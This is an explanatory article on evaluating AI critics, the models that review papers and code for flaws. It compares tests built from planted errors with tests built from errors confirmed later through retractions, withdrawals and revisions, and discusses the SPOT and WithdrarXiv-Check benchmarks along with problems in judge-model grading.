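# Testing AI Critics on Flaws That Were Confirmed Only Later

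## Why test critics on flaws that were found later

An AI critic is a model asked to find and describe the flaws in a piece of work, such as a scientific paper, a proof, a program, or another model's answer. Most current critics are large language models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Some only read and comment, while others can also run code or search the web. People use critics because AI systems now produce more work than people can check carefully, and some of that work is hard to check at all. One way to measure how well a critic finds flaws is to give it work with errors that nobody noticed at release but someone confirmed later.

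*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a code-reviewing model built at OpenAI because the volume of machine-written code quickly exceeds what people can oversee thoroughly. By October 2025, the model was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company. Science has begun to use AI reviewers at scale too. For its 2026 meeting, the AI conference AAAI attached one AI-written review to each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). The reviews took less than a day to generate and cost under a dollar apiece.

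User surveys only partly show whether such reviews are any good. In the AAAI survey, 53.9% of respondents judged the AI reviews useful, yet 49.4% of the reviewers and chairs agreed that the AI review had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. Surveys also miss some failures, because a reader who missed an error will not mark the critic down for missing it too. To judge critics better than surveys can, testers need work whose flaws they already know.

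### Flags, recall and precision

A flag is one flaw that a critic reports, whether or not it is real. Testers compare the flags with an answer key, which lists the known flaws in the work. Recall is the share of known flaws that the critic finds. Precision is the share of its flags that are real flaws.

Suppose a paper has four known flaws, A to D, and a critic raises ten flags. Three of them describe A, B and C, so recall is 3/4, or 75%. An expert then goes through the other seven and decides that two point to genuine errors missing from the key and five point to nothing. Five flags in ten are real, and precision is 50%. (Had nobody checked those seven, the tester might have reported 30%.)

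Suppose the critic runs twice more on the same paper. The second run finds A and B, and the third finds A and D. Pass@k is the share of known flaws found at least once in k independent runs. Recall averages 58% over the three single runs, but pass@3 is 100% because every known flaw was found in at least one run. The extra runs also add false flags, which pass@k ignores.

Recall alone is easy to inflate. A critic that objects to everything will catch many real flaws, but nobody will be able to use it. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) includes a test in which three models read full articles from eight journals and reported whether each contained "clear errors". GPT-OSS 120B claimed such errors in over 90% of the articles from six of the journals, and Gemma 3 27B claimed them in almost every article. A spot check found that some claims were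 wrong and others were correct but minor, such as a missing decimal point.

The penalty for false positives can change which critic looks best. In *SciReview*, a benchmark of conceptual errors that experts planted in research texts, GPT-5.4 had the highest average recall, 62%. Under a rule that disqualifies any run with a false positive, its score fell to 10%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 45%. That rule is stricter than most users would want, but Trębacz and colleagues did give up some recall in their deployed reviewer, arguing that developers will bypass a tool that produces too many false positives.

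### Planted flaws

To get an answer key, experimenters usually take work they believe to be sound, insert an error, record what they changed, and give the altered version to the critic. This technique is older than AI critics. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, cites controlled trials in which experimenters inserted errors into manuscripts and human reviewers noticed only about 25% to 33% of them.

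A planted flaw can be very small. In one example from *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), a speed-up of 2.25 times becomes 2.5 times in the abstract or introduction but stays the same in the results. In another, a method that performs about as well as its predecessors is described as beating them all. Some designs, such as the one in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), also include an unaltered copy of each paper to measure how often a critic objects when no flaw has been planted.

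*FLAWS*, a benchmark of 713 paper-error pairs, shows how far the process can run without people. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, started from 623 papers accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. Two models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, extracted each paper's central claims and rewrote passages so as to undermine them. The team first dropped errors that the planting model itself rated too easy, along with edits that did not match the paper's text. Each model then tried to find the errors it had planted, and the team threw out the ones it found. Of the 9,154 errors that GPT-5 wrote, 1,358 got as far as this search and 632 escaped it. On the finished set the best of five critics, again GPT-5, located 39.1% of the errors when it could return up to ten passages per paper. (The benchmark labels this figure k = 10, but the ten are ranked passages in one answer, not ten runs, so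 it is not pass@10.)

Scores from 2026 look much higher. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 and the worst, a commercial reviewing tool, caught 30. Running the same model three times turned up no additional errors, but pooling every system's output brought the total to 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted something whose absence a careful reader should notice, such as the statement that a study had reported all its measures.

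Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, got nearly the same top figure with a different method. They planted errors in papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics, and tested review systems that read a paper in several stages. On a 24-paper subset, the strongest system found 71.6% of the errors, and six models together found 83.3%. The strongest system found 85.2% of the errors in experimental design and analysis, but only 47.3% of local mathematical edits such as a flipped sign.

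The makers of a planted test choose how difficult it is, so the move from 39% to 71% does not measure progress, although the models did improve. Xi and colleagues discarded the flaws that their planting models could find. Litvak's first batch of errors was so easy that the models caught nearly all of them, so Litvak made the next ones harder by deleting text. In either case, a different filter would have produced a different number. Planted flaws are good for comparing critics on the same set, but they are a rather poor guide to how much a critic would catch in a paper that nobody has tampered with.

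In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a critic for code and tested it on two sets of errors. For the first set, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had caught it in review. They were also told to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The second set held bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself and that a human rater had already pointed out. The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to spot, but ChatGPT had not made them itself. A person had already caught every bug in the second set, so neither set contained natural errors that people had overlooked.

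### What planting leaves out

Someone who plants a flaw has to understand it. Planted flaws can still be very hard to find, because the critic does not know where to look. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked experts, most of them with doctorates, to revise wrong solutions to science questions until the solutions could fool a non-expert who had time and an internet connection. But the expert who wrote such a solution can explain the error in a sentence or two, and the answer key depends on that explanation.

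Flaws that no available expert could explain are harder to handle. In another part of *FindTheFlaws*, a model answered medical questions unaided, getting some right and some wrong, and clinicians judged its reasoning. For 97 of the 319 questions, neither of two clinicians arrived at the official answer, and the team left those questions out of its results. This was the right choice for a clean dataset, but it also removed many of the cases in which people could not reliably tell good work from bad, which is when they would most want a critic.

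Having a model plant the errors does not avoid this problem, because somebody must still confirm that the inserted passage is wrong. When Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of their machine-planted errors by hand, they judged 33 valid, two not errors and five ambiguous. If a model planted an error too deep for its auditors to confirm, they would presumably judge it ambiguous or mistake it for sound work.

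The other limit is that planted errors may not look like real ones. The cleanest comparison comes from hardware design. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) gave twelve models two faulty versions of each of 42 circuit designs. One version had a bug that a code-writing model had made by mistake, and the other had a bug planted by changing a single operator in correct code. Over 504 verdicts on each kind, the models passed the real bugs as correct 28 times and the planted ones 9 times. Because both kinds of bug came from the same designs, the gap can't be explained by one set coming from harder tasks. But changing a single operator is a very crude way to plant a bug, and the gap might shrink with subtler methods.

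The gap looks wider for scientific papers, but the comparison is looser. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) report that their review system caught more than 70% of the contradictions planted in papers' main claims, counting a contradiction as caught if any of four reviews mentioned it. In papers withdrawn by their authors, the same system found between 16% and 26% of the acknowledged errors, depending on how strictly a judge model decided whether the system's flags matched the answer key. But the planted errors were in AI conference papers, while the withdrawn papers came mostly from theoretical mathematics and physics, so some unknown part of the drop is due to the change of subject.

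A critic's score on planted flaws is not an upper or lower bound on how it would do with real errors. It would be an upper bound if planted flaws were always easier, but people found McAleese and colleagues' planted bugs harder than the natural ones that raters had already caught. Litvak makes the same point about the psychology set, noting that nobody knows how errors are distributed in real papers.

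### Using errors that came to light later

The alternative is to wait for somebody to find errors that arose by themselves. A later-confirmed flaw is an error that people made in ordinary work, missed at release and established afterwards. Its confirmation is the event that establishes it, and the discovery delay is the time between release and confirmation. A test that uses such flaws has four steps.

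1. Take the work as it stood before the discovery: the article without its correction notice, the first version of the preprint, the program just before the repair.
2. Hide everything that people have learned since. This covers later versions and retraction marks, and also whatever the critic could look up. Teo and colleagues switched off their system's literature search for the withdrawn papers, because it might have found the withdrawal comments online.
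3. Ask the critic for flaws, with no hint about what or where they are.
4. Compare its flags with the flaw that later came to light, using human graders or a judge model.

SPOT is a test set of this type. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) describes it as a collection of verified mistakes that led to errata or retractions.

Flaws that were found later are real errors rather than ones invented for the test, and the authors and any reviewers missed them. A critic that finds such a flaw in the original version has done something that the people responsible for the work failed to do at the time. But people did eventually understand every flaw in the answer key, so the method can't test whether a critic finds flaws that people could never verify.

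A good deal depends on what counts as confirmation, because the various kinds establish different things.

| Confirmation | What happens | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratum | Authors or publisher correct a released work | A particular statement was wrong | Whether the error mattered |
| Retraction or withdrawal | A journal or the authors disown the work | Readers should no longer rely on it | Where the flaw lies, and whether the cause was an error or misconduct |
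| Author's revision | The authors post a changed version | They preferred the new text | Whether the old text was wrong or only unclear, unless they say so |
| CVE | A software vulnerability receives a public identifier | Certain versions of a program had a recognised security weakness | Which lines of code cause it, unless the record links to a repair |
| Replication result | Another team repeats a study and does not get the reported effect | The claim has less support than it seemed to have | Whether the original study contained a mistake that a reader could have seen |

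An official correction may be trivial. In a random sample of 100 corrections to European Union law, *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) counts 46 as serious. A test set that included every erratum would therefore reward critics partly for proofreading.

Withdrawals have nearly the opposite defect, because the problem is usually serious but the withdrawal note often fails to specify the exact error. Xi and colleagues give this as a reason for planting errors instead. In an example from Teo and colleagues, the author's note mentions only a flaw in Lemma 9. Their critic had objected that the proof relied on Lemmas 7 and 9, whose correctness the paper did not convincingly establish, and had singled out the intricate algorithm in Lemma 9. The judge model, told to accept only exact matches, gave no credit. The note is too short to show whether the critic had found the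 flaw or had only noticed that the lemma was complicated.

Failed replications are the least direct evidence of a specific error. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that large projects reproduced 36% of the tested results in psychology and 61% in experimental economics, so many findings are doubtful. But a study can fail to replicate because of bad luck in sampling, even if the paper contains no error. It is reasonable to ask a critic how likely such a finding is to hold up, while asking it to locate "the flaw" assumes that the text contains one.

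Even with a well-described flaw and a careful grader, three problems remain. First, the critic may already have seen the answer in its training data or through a search during the test, which is called contamination. Second, a flag that matches nothing in the answer key may be a false alarm or a real flaw that nobody has confirmed yet. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own test on known bugs. Third, the flaws that people eventually discover may differ from those that are never discovered. Because of this selection bias, a critic's score on discovered flaws could be a poor guide to how well it finds undiscovered ones.

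## Test sets from retracted, withdrawn and corrected papers

After researchers find a serious mistake in their own paper, the flawed text often stays available. The most convenient source of such papers is arXiv, a website where researchers, mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science, post papers without waiting for a journal. Authors can withdraw a paper there and leave a short comment explaining why. The earlier version remains online, so a test can give it to an AI critic and use the comment as the answer key.

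Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) worked with arXiv to compile these withdrawals and their comments into a dataset called WithdrarXiv, which covers more than 14,000 papers withdrawn up to September 2024. They grouped similar comments, read the groups to settle on ten reasons for withdrawal, and had GPT-4 assign each comment to one of them. Critical errors were the most common reason (6,018 cases, or about 40%), while unfinished work accounted for 3,143 and plagiarism for 136. GPT-4's sorting seems reliable enough for this purpose. On 1,620 comments that the team labelled by hand, it scored 0.997 out of 1 for critical errors on a measure that combines precision and recall.

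Two test sets from 2025, WithdrarXiv-Check and SPOT, start from those 6,018 cases, and most of the work of building them was discarding cases.

### WithdrarXiv-Check

Some withdrawal comments describe the error precisely enough to grade an AI critic against. One author explained that an integral on page 7 does converge in a certain limit, contrary to what the paper had claimed. Others wrote only that their paper contained some mistakes, which gives a grader nothing to compare a critic's objection with. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (Zhang and Abernethy, 2025) therefore used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to check whether each comment clearly specified the error, and only 2,190 of the 6,018 comments passed.

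Zhang and Abernethy then went through the 2,190 by hand. They removed comments that Gemini had wrongly kept, repeated versions of the same paper, and papers in languages other than English. They also removed a batch of comments that all cited a crucial sign error in equation 1, in identical words. arXiv seems to have offered this sentence as a template in its early years. Finally, they dropped flaws that a reader was unlikely to detect from the manuscript alone, such as a bug in the authors' code or an error in another paper that the work relied on.

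This left 1,225 papers. A random fifth of them, 245 papers, became the test set, and the other 980 are available for training critics. The test papers date from 2007 to 2024 and have a median length of 14 pages. About half are in mathematics, and most of the rest are in physics or computer science.

### SPOT

In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) added PubPeer as a second source to get confirmed errors from a wider range of sciences. On PubPeer, people comment anonymously on published papers and report anything from faulty statistics to manipulated images. The team also tried the preprint sites for medicine and biology, but got only 1 paper from medRxiv and 13 from bioRxiv.

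| Filter | Left from WithdrarXiv / PubPeer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o keeps reports that point to a specific section, figure, equation or table | 1,855 / 25,378 | A grader needs a definite error in a definite place |
| GPT-4o drops flaws that need outside material, and the team drops papers from before 2024 | 58 / 215 | The critic sees only the paper, and it may have met older papers in training |
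| The team keeps errors that the authors acknowledged, and checks each one by hand | 83 papers with 91 errors, from both sources together | The answer key should contain no disputed errors |

Son and colleagues give a single count for the two filters in the second row. The date filter probably accounts for most of the papers removed from WithdrarXiv, since that collection goes back to arXiv's start in 1991. In the last step, one group of annotators fetched each paper's archived file and checked that the error was still visible in it. They wrote a short description of the error and copied out the authors' admission. A second group then audited their work.

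Of the 91 errors, 37 are in equations or proofs, 27 are duplicated figures and 18 are mismatches between numbers in different parts of a paper. The remaining nine involve statistics, mislabelled materials or experimental set-ups. Authors published corrections for 59 of the errors and retracted their papers over the other 32. Duplicated figures were so common at first that Son and colleagues removed many of them to stop one type from dominating. The mix of errors in SPOT therefore differs from that in the literature, which makes results for each type of error easier to interpret than an overall score.

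### Why the flaws must be self-contained and acknowledged

*How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of benchmarks, describes SPOT's errors as "author-acknowledged" and "self-contained".

 Both conditions make scoring cleaner, and both leave something out.

A critic in these tests is given only the paper, so it can't find a bug in unpublished code. Nor can it tell that an image was reused from an earlier paper by the same authors if the image looks fine on its own. Both teams removed such cases because missing these flaws wouldn't show that a critic is poor. The scores therefore apply only to errors that are visible on the page. Bad data and faulty code ruin studies too, and a critic that can run programs or look up references might do well at finding them, but neither test set can measure that.

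The other condition is that the authors themselves must acknowledge the error. On arXiv this is usually easy to establish, because authors withdraw their own papers. On PubPeer an anonymous stranger makes the accusation, so Son and colleagues kept a comment only if the authors replied and admitted the mistake. They applied this rule even when an error looked evident, because many of the papers deal with open research questions.

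This rule is sensible because authors know their own work better than an annotator reading it for the first time, and they have little to gain from confessing to an error that isn't there. An admission is therefore strong evidence of a flaw, but silence is much weaker evidence that there is none, since an author may be busy, embarrassed or dishonest. As a result, the rule removes an unknown number of genuine flaws along with false accusations.

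An admission also covers only what the author is willing to admit. One 2024 paper in SPOT argues that human emissions of carbon dioxide are negligible next to natural sources. It used a base-10 logarithm in a formula that needs the natural logarithm, which made the warming effect come out about 2.3 times too small. OpenAI's model o3 found this error, the one in the answer key. In the same answer, o3 objected that the paper confuses the few years that a single molecule of carbon dioxide stays in the air with the centuries that an added amount takes to disappear. This objection is correct and standard in climate science, and it damages the paper's argument more than the logarithm error does. But it is not in the answer key, and SPOT's scoring treats every unmatched flag as false, so raising it lowered o3's precision.

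### What the models of spring 2025 found

Both teams tested models that were current in spring 2025. For SPOT, Son and colleagues gave each model the text and images of a paper and asked it to list every error that undermined the paper's scientific validity, with the location and a description of each. A flag counted as correct if it gave the right location and GPT-4.1, used as a judge, classified its description as matching the known error. They ran each model eight times on each paper.

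For WithdrarXiv-Check, Zhang and Abernethy asked each critic model once per paper for up to five of the most critical problems. The critics had no web access. Two judge models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared these problems with the author's comment, and a match counted only if both judges accepted it.

| Critic | SPOT recall | SPOT precision | SPOT pass@4 | WithdrarXiv-Check, flaws found from PDFs |
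|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 21.1% | 6.1% | 37.8% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 10.1% | 3.1% | 25.9% | 39.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning (Anthropic) | 6.0% | 3.0% | 18.6% | 11.0% |

On SPOT, even the best critic missed about four errors in five on a single reading, and roughly fifteen of every sixteen flags it raised matched no error in the answer key. Openly available models did worse. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had a recall of 0.9%.

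Recall varied widely by type of error. In four runs, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated figures. GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before answering, found 44.4% of the duplicated figures but under 5% of the errors in equations and proofs. o3's overall score would have been lower if Son and colleagues had kept all the duplicated figures they first collected, and much higher if they had included no figures at all. Its recall was 34.6% on the 48 errors that a reader can detect from text alone.

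That accounts for part of the gap between o3's 21.1% on SPOT and its 48.2% on WithdrarXiv-Check, where most papers are mathematical. Other possible causes are that SPOT's scoring also requires the right location, and that many WithdrarXiv-Check papers are old enough to have been in the models' training data. The two precision figures differ even more because the teams measured different things. Zhang and Abernethy had the judges read each paper and decide whether each flag was a real problem, whether or not the author had mentioned it. Both judges accepted 29.5% of o3's flags on average. If Zhang and Abernethy had counted only flags that matched the author's comment, as Son and colleagues did, the figure would have been about 10%.

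Some of the misses have little to do with scientific understanding, because the models could recognise some errors on a single page that they had overlooked in the full paper. Son and colleagues took 36 errors outside equations and proofs and gave the models only the page that contained the error. Recall rose by 13.5 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 8.5 points for o3.

File format also affects scores. When Zhang and Abernethy supplied papers as PDFs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported no problems in 64.9% of them. When they supplied the LaTeX source, the typesetting code in which most mathematicians write, Claude's score rose from 11.0% to 24.1%, while Gemini's scores fell slightly. Testing only PDFs would have greatly understated Claude's ability to find errors.

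### Criticising the wrong section

Son and colleagues also asked specialists to read what o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written about several papers, including an algebraic geometry preprint, *Multiplicative Chow-Künneth decomposition and homology splitting of configuration spaces* (Petersen and Tommasi, 2024). The preprint studied configuration spaces, which are formed by all the ways of placing a fixed number of distinct points on a geometric shape. It claimed that, for a certain class of shapes, the cohomology of these spaces (an algebraic record of their holes) splits into simpler pieces, and it used this result to do calculations that had been out of reach.

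Petersen and Tommasi posted the preprint in mid-January 2024 and withdrew it about a month later, after finding a gap in the core arguments for Theorems 1.8 and 1.13. The gap invalidated most of the paper, leaving only Section 3 unaffected.

Both models criticised only Section 3. o3 claimed that one term in a formula should not depend on a certain parameter. The formula rests on the Eichler–Shimura isomorphism, a theorem that connects cohomology with modular forms, which are highly symmetrical functions from number theory. The specialist found that the formula was right. It appears in the preprint in a form that is rare online, and showing that it agrees with the usual form takes real knowledge of several subjects. Gemini claimed that one of the section's results contradicted the paper's own derivation. Its calculation was reasonable in outline but started from a false value for one of the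 quantities.

This is one paper, and each model read it once. Still, an author who took the two objections seriously would have spent hours rechecking the one sound part of the paper. Both objections name a specific formula, describe what is supposedly wrong with it and propose a correction, and only someone who knows the field could tell that they are mistaken.

One possible explanation is that Section 3 contains explicit calculations, which a model can compare with formulas it has memorized. A gap in a proof is an unjustified step, so it gives the model nothing similar to compare. Son and colleagues did not test this idea, and o3 found some errors of this type in other proofs.

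It can be hard to tell whether a critic has found the flaw, as a second mathematical preprint, on shapes defined by a single polynomial equation, shows. Its authors withdrew it because they had accidentally made an assumption about certain numbers attached to the shapes, so Theorem 2.3 held only under an extra condition. At first, the software that converted the file to text lost some mathematical symbols, and both models reported the damage as errors by the authors. After the team repaired the text, o3 reported no errors, while Gemini reported several, including that Theorem 2.3 relied on a hidden assumption.

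Gemini flagged the same theorem as the withdrawal note, apparently for the same reason, but its objection concerned a different assumption, the existence of a certain polynomial, which the specialist did not consider an error. A grader who compared the flag with the note without following the mathematics could have counted it as a hit.

### How far the judges disagree

Judge models often have little more than a flag and a short comment to work from. Zhang and Abernethy used them because recruiting experts for so many papers would have cost too much, and they published each judge's verdicts separately. When o3 raised flags from PDFs, it found the flaw in 80.4% of the papers according to Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in 50.2% according to o3 as a judge of the same flags.

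Of the 245 papers, Gemini counted 197 as hits and o3 counted 123. Both counted 118 as hits, leaving 79 that only Gemini counted and 5 that only o3 did. The two judges applied different standards to the same evidence, and o3's was stricter.

One verdict suggests that Gemini accepted matches that were only probable. An author had withdrawn a paper over an error in equation 13. The critic had reported a missing factor in an equation, which it identified by the preceding sentence instead of by number. Gemini judged that this was very probably equation 13 and accepted the match. The match may have been correct, but Zhang and Abernethy had told the judges to answer no unless they were certain. They found Gemini far less responsive to such instructions than o3.

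Teo and colleagues provide some independent evidence about which judge model is more reliable. For their own benchmark of planted contradictions, they gave several judge models reviews of the unaltered papers, which did not contain the contradictions, so the right answer was always that the review had not found the contradiction. o3 answered correctly 99.9% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 93.1%. On the looser outlines that the review system wrote while reading, o3's accuracy was 97.4%, while Gemini's fell to 72.4%. But o3 was too strict with genuine detections, recognising only 86.8% in a set of 50 reviews that people had identified as such.

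If o3 missed genuine matches at the same rate on WithdrarXiv-Check, and accepted few false ones, the true share of flaws found would be about 58%. This estimate is rough because planted contradictions are easier to describe precisely than the flaws reported in most withdrawal comments. It suggests that the stricter judge was closer to the truth, and that requiring both judges to agree made the published 48.2% somewhat too low.

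The choice of judge has less effect on which critic ranks first. Both judges ranked o3 first and Claude 3.7 Sonnet last. In between, Gemini placed OpenAI's smaller model o4-mini ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, while o3 placed it slightly behind. Neither judge favoured its own maker's models here. One consistent judge may therefore be good enough for comparing critics, but it is not good enough for deciding whether a critic finds half or four fifths of the flaws.

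### Scores from 2026

Newer systems have done much better on SPOT, at least in mathematics. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* reports a test on 26 SPOT papers in mathematics and computer science, which contain 29 errors in equations or proofs. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the errors (55.2%), and the Paper Assistant Tool, which runs on the same model, found 26 (89.7%). The tool divides a paper into sections, uses more computation on the harder ones, has separate agents check each section with access to the whole paper, and merges their reports.

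In one case, the extra computation exposed a false claim in a paper on dual Banach spaces, which are infinite-dimensional spaces with a notion of length. The paper claimed that maps of a certain kind never increase size, in a strong technical sense. The single call accepted this claim, but the full tool constructed a counterexample that invalidated the paper's main theorem.

Google's team prints 21.1% beside its own results as the best earlier score, while warning that the numbers are not directly comparable. The comparison is in fact quite unfair to o3, because 21.1% is its recall on all of SPOT, including the duplicated figures. Son and colleagues also published o3's results for each type of error, and these give a better baseline. (Their detailed results put o3's pass@4 on equations and proofs at 67.5%, slightly above the 62.6% in their main text.)

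| System | Errors tested | Effort | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, 2025 | 91, all types | One run | 21.1% |
| o3, 2025 | 37, equations and proofs | One run | 33.6% |
| o3, 2025 | 37, equations and proofs | Four runs | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026 | 29, equations and proofs | One run | 55.2% |
| Paper Assistant Tool, 2026 | 29, equations and proofs | Many coordinated calls | 89.7% |

With this baseline, the gain is about 22 percentage points for a single run, and about the same for systems that get several attempts. Part of the gain comes from the grading. Google's grader accepted any flag that was logically equivalent to the known error, whereas Son and colleagues also required the location to match. On WithdrarXiv-Check, using a different judge changed o3's score by 30 points with the same critic. Google's grades are more trustworthy than Gemini's verdicts on that benchmark, because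 a member of Google's team checked every grade by hand. The 2026 models have also had more opportunity to learn about the papers in Son and colleagues' test set, which were new when they were chosen. The models have almost certainly improved, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Google's team concludes that a single model call on every arXiv submission would have caught more than half of these errors before the papers appeared. That holds only if the authors would have recognised the correct flag among the others, and the test did not measure precision. In the team's example of why precision matters, a model raises ten issues per run and has a 10% chance per run of finding the critical error, so somebody has to read about 100 issues to find it. When Google offered an earlier version of the tool to authors at two computer science conferences, over 90% of those who answered a survey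 called the feedback mostly or very helpful, but only 55.8% at one conference and 64.8% at the other considered it mostly or entirely factual.

Teo and colleagues (2026) tested their review system on WithdrarXiv-Check and reported scores of 16% to 26%, below o3's 48.2%. The lower scores may reflect the system's setup rather than a step backwards. It runs on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, writes a general conference review instead of a list of errors, and examines at most ten pages of a paper's main text in depth. Teo and colleagues left out the 34 longest papers, but many of the remaining 211 are longer than ten pages.

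Comparing results from a single model shows more clearly how much the task matters. Teo and colleagues also tested an older system, the AI Reviewer, which fills in a conference's review form several times and merges the results. They ran it on o4-mini, and o3 judged that it had found the exact flaw in 9.0% of the papers. When Zhang and Abernethy simply asked o4-mini for the five most critical problems, o3, again the judge, scored it at 40.4%. The two tests differ in other ways, including which papers they covered, but these differences are unlikely to explain a fourfold gap. A review form asks about originality, clarity and significance as well as correctness, which leaves a critic less space to discuss the error that invalidates the paper.

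## Test sets from mathematics papers that their authors later revised

An author who finds a repairable mistake in a preprint doesn't need to withdraw it. arXiv's help page *Withdrawing an article* tells authors who are updating a paper to post a replacement instead.

Replacements suit tests of AI critics well. Another help page, *To replace an article*, explains that authors can't change a public paper without creating a new version. Every earlier version stays online, so a tester can give a critic the faulty version and use the corrected one to work out where the flaw lay. Because authors can replace a paper without retracting it, the record also includes ordinary, repairable errors, whereas SPOT, the test set that Son and colleagues built, covers only errors serious enough to prompt an erratum or a retraction.

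Corrections to journal articles are harder to trace. Castillo-Ramirez observes in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (2026) that mathematicians are used to mistakes in published work but rarely correct them in public. Specialists share corrections with one another, but the papers stay unchanged.

### When a revision confirms a flaw

Authors replace papers to correct errors, but also to add references, fix typos or explain something better, so a new version does not by itself show that the old one was wrong. arXiv asks authors to give the reason in a Comments field, and warns that readers who find no reason will generally assume the worst. But one of its sample comments is "Revised argument in section 3, results unchanged", which doesn't show whether the old argument was wrong or merely clumsy.

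Two test sets from 2026 handle this doubt differently. ArxivMathGradingBench relies on comments in which the authors mention an error. MathErrataBench starts from the corrections and counts a passage as flawed only if the paper gives a concrete reason to think so.

### ArxivMathGradingBench

For *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) searched the revision comments of mathematics papers posted between 2023 and 2025. They kept comments that contained a word such as "error", "flaw" or "wrong" and also mentioned a lemma, theorem or proposition. Some of these comments were only about minor corrections, such as typos in a proof, so they used a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, to remove those that described no real mistake. They then checked the remaining papers by hand until they had 100 papers with 109 known errors. A critic receives the PDF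 of the version before the correction and returns a list of errors with their locations.

The answer key records where each error is, but not what it is. In a paper on dynamical systems, the author thanks a reader for spotting a miscalculation in Lemma 4.1 and adds that the main results are unchanged. In a paper on algebraic surfaces, the proof of Lemma 5 fails, and the author no longer knows whether the main result is true. The comment on a number theory paper mentions only minor corrections to Theorem 1.5 and Lemma 2.1. The key lists these errors as "Lemma 4.1", "Lemma 5" and "Theorem 1.5, Lemma 2.1", and they all count equally.

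A critic can therefore get credit when it objects to the right lemma for the wrong reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistaken objection to Theorem 2.3 in one of the SPOT preprints would have received credit here.

The key is also incomplete because authors mention only some of what they fix. One comment reports a major error in the proof of Theorem 3.1 and "other flawed proofs", but the key lists only Theorem 3.1. Barkallah and colleagues therefore treat their precision figures as lower bounds.

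### Checking a proof module by module

Barkallah and colleagues wanted the test set to try out a method for checking long proofs. A reader of a long proof has to remember what each symbol means and under which conditions each earlier result holds. Language models have a similar difficulty, and their performance tends to drop as the input gets longer. Proofs written in a formal language such as Lean avoid the problem because they consist of separate units with explicit premises and conclusions, which a computer can check one at a time. The team's five-step method is meant to bring some of this benefit to proofs in ordinary mathematical prose.

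1. A model rewrites the paper as a set of modules. Each module states its premises, its conclusion and a proof of that conclusion, and relies only on results that come before it.
2. The model compares the rewrite with the original and corrects any differences. A rewrite that silently repaired a mistake would hide it from the later steps.
3. The model checks each module separately. It may assume that the results a module borrows are true, but it must confirm that their conditions are met.
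4. The model goes back to the original paper with the list of objections, discards those that only the rewriting caused, and gives the location of the rest.
5. The whole process runs several times, and the final list includes every error location from any run.

A flawed solution to a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad shows why this can help. An early step proved that a certain set S cannot contain both a number d and its negative, −d. A later lemma used this result as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in S have the same sign. That does not follow, because the set {1, −2} contains numbers of both signs but no number together with its negative. In the modular version, the earlier result appears right beside the proof that misuses it, and the model detected the mismatch.

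On ArxivMathGradingBench, the team compared the modular method with a plain instruction to referee the PDF, using GPT-5.4 mini for both. The modular method found more of the known errors and raised fewer unmatched flags, whether it ran once or eight times. Even after eight runs, both approaches caught only about 60% of the known errors (pass@8). In a test on 35 of the papers, the full-sized GPT-5.4 also did considerably better with modules than without.

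The modular method uses many more model calls than a plain reading, so Barkallah and colleagues tested on competition problems whether the extra computation explains its gain. They had the model judge a solution one original step at a time, with the whole solution in view, which took about as many calls per run as checking the modules. This approach needed six runs, or about 56 calls, to find as many errors as a single plain reading, so splitting up the work is not enough. The modular method also needs its fourth step, because it did worse than a plain reading when the model had to accept every objection from the third step.

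The team then tested whether the gain survives when a critic must also give the right reason, using proofs that AI systems had written for research problems and that mathematicians had refereed. This set has only 16 proofs, with 24 errors in total, but the referees had described what was wrong. With GPT-5.5, a single modular run found 66% of the errors at 77% precision, while a plain reading found 54% at 76%. That difference of about three errors could easily be luck. The referees were also the first people to assess the proofs, so these are not flaws that were confirmed only later.

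### MathErrataBench

The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence built a larger test set, MathErrataBench, and describes it in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on the team's language models. It contains 200 preprints with 717 known issues, mostly in numerical analysis, the study of methods for computing approximate answers to mathematical problems. Most of the issues were identified from corrections in later arXiv versions. The critic receives each paper's full LaTeX source and has to give the location and severity of each issue, explain it, and say whether it affects a formal result, a claim in the prose, an algorithm or something else.

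An issue is a single root defect in the mathematics, meaning a claim, definition, construction, or step in a proof or algorithm that is false, ill-defined, incomplete or unsupported as written. Typos, matters of style and skipped routine algebra do not count.

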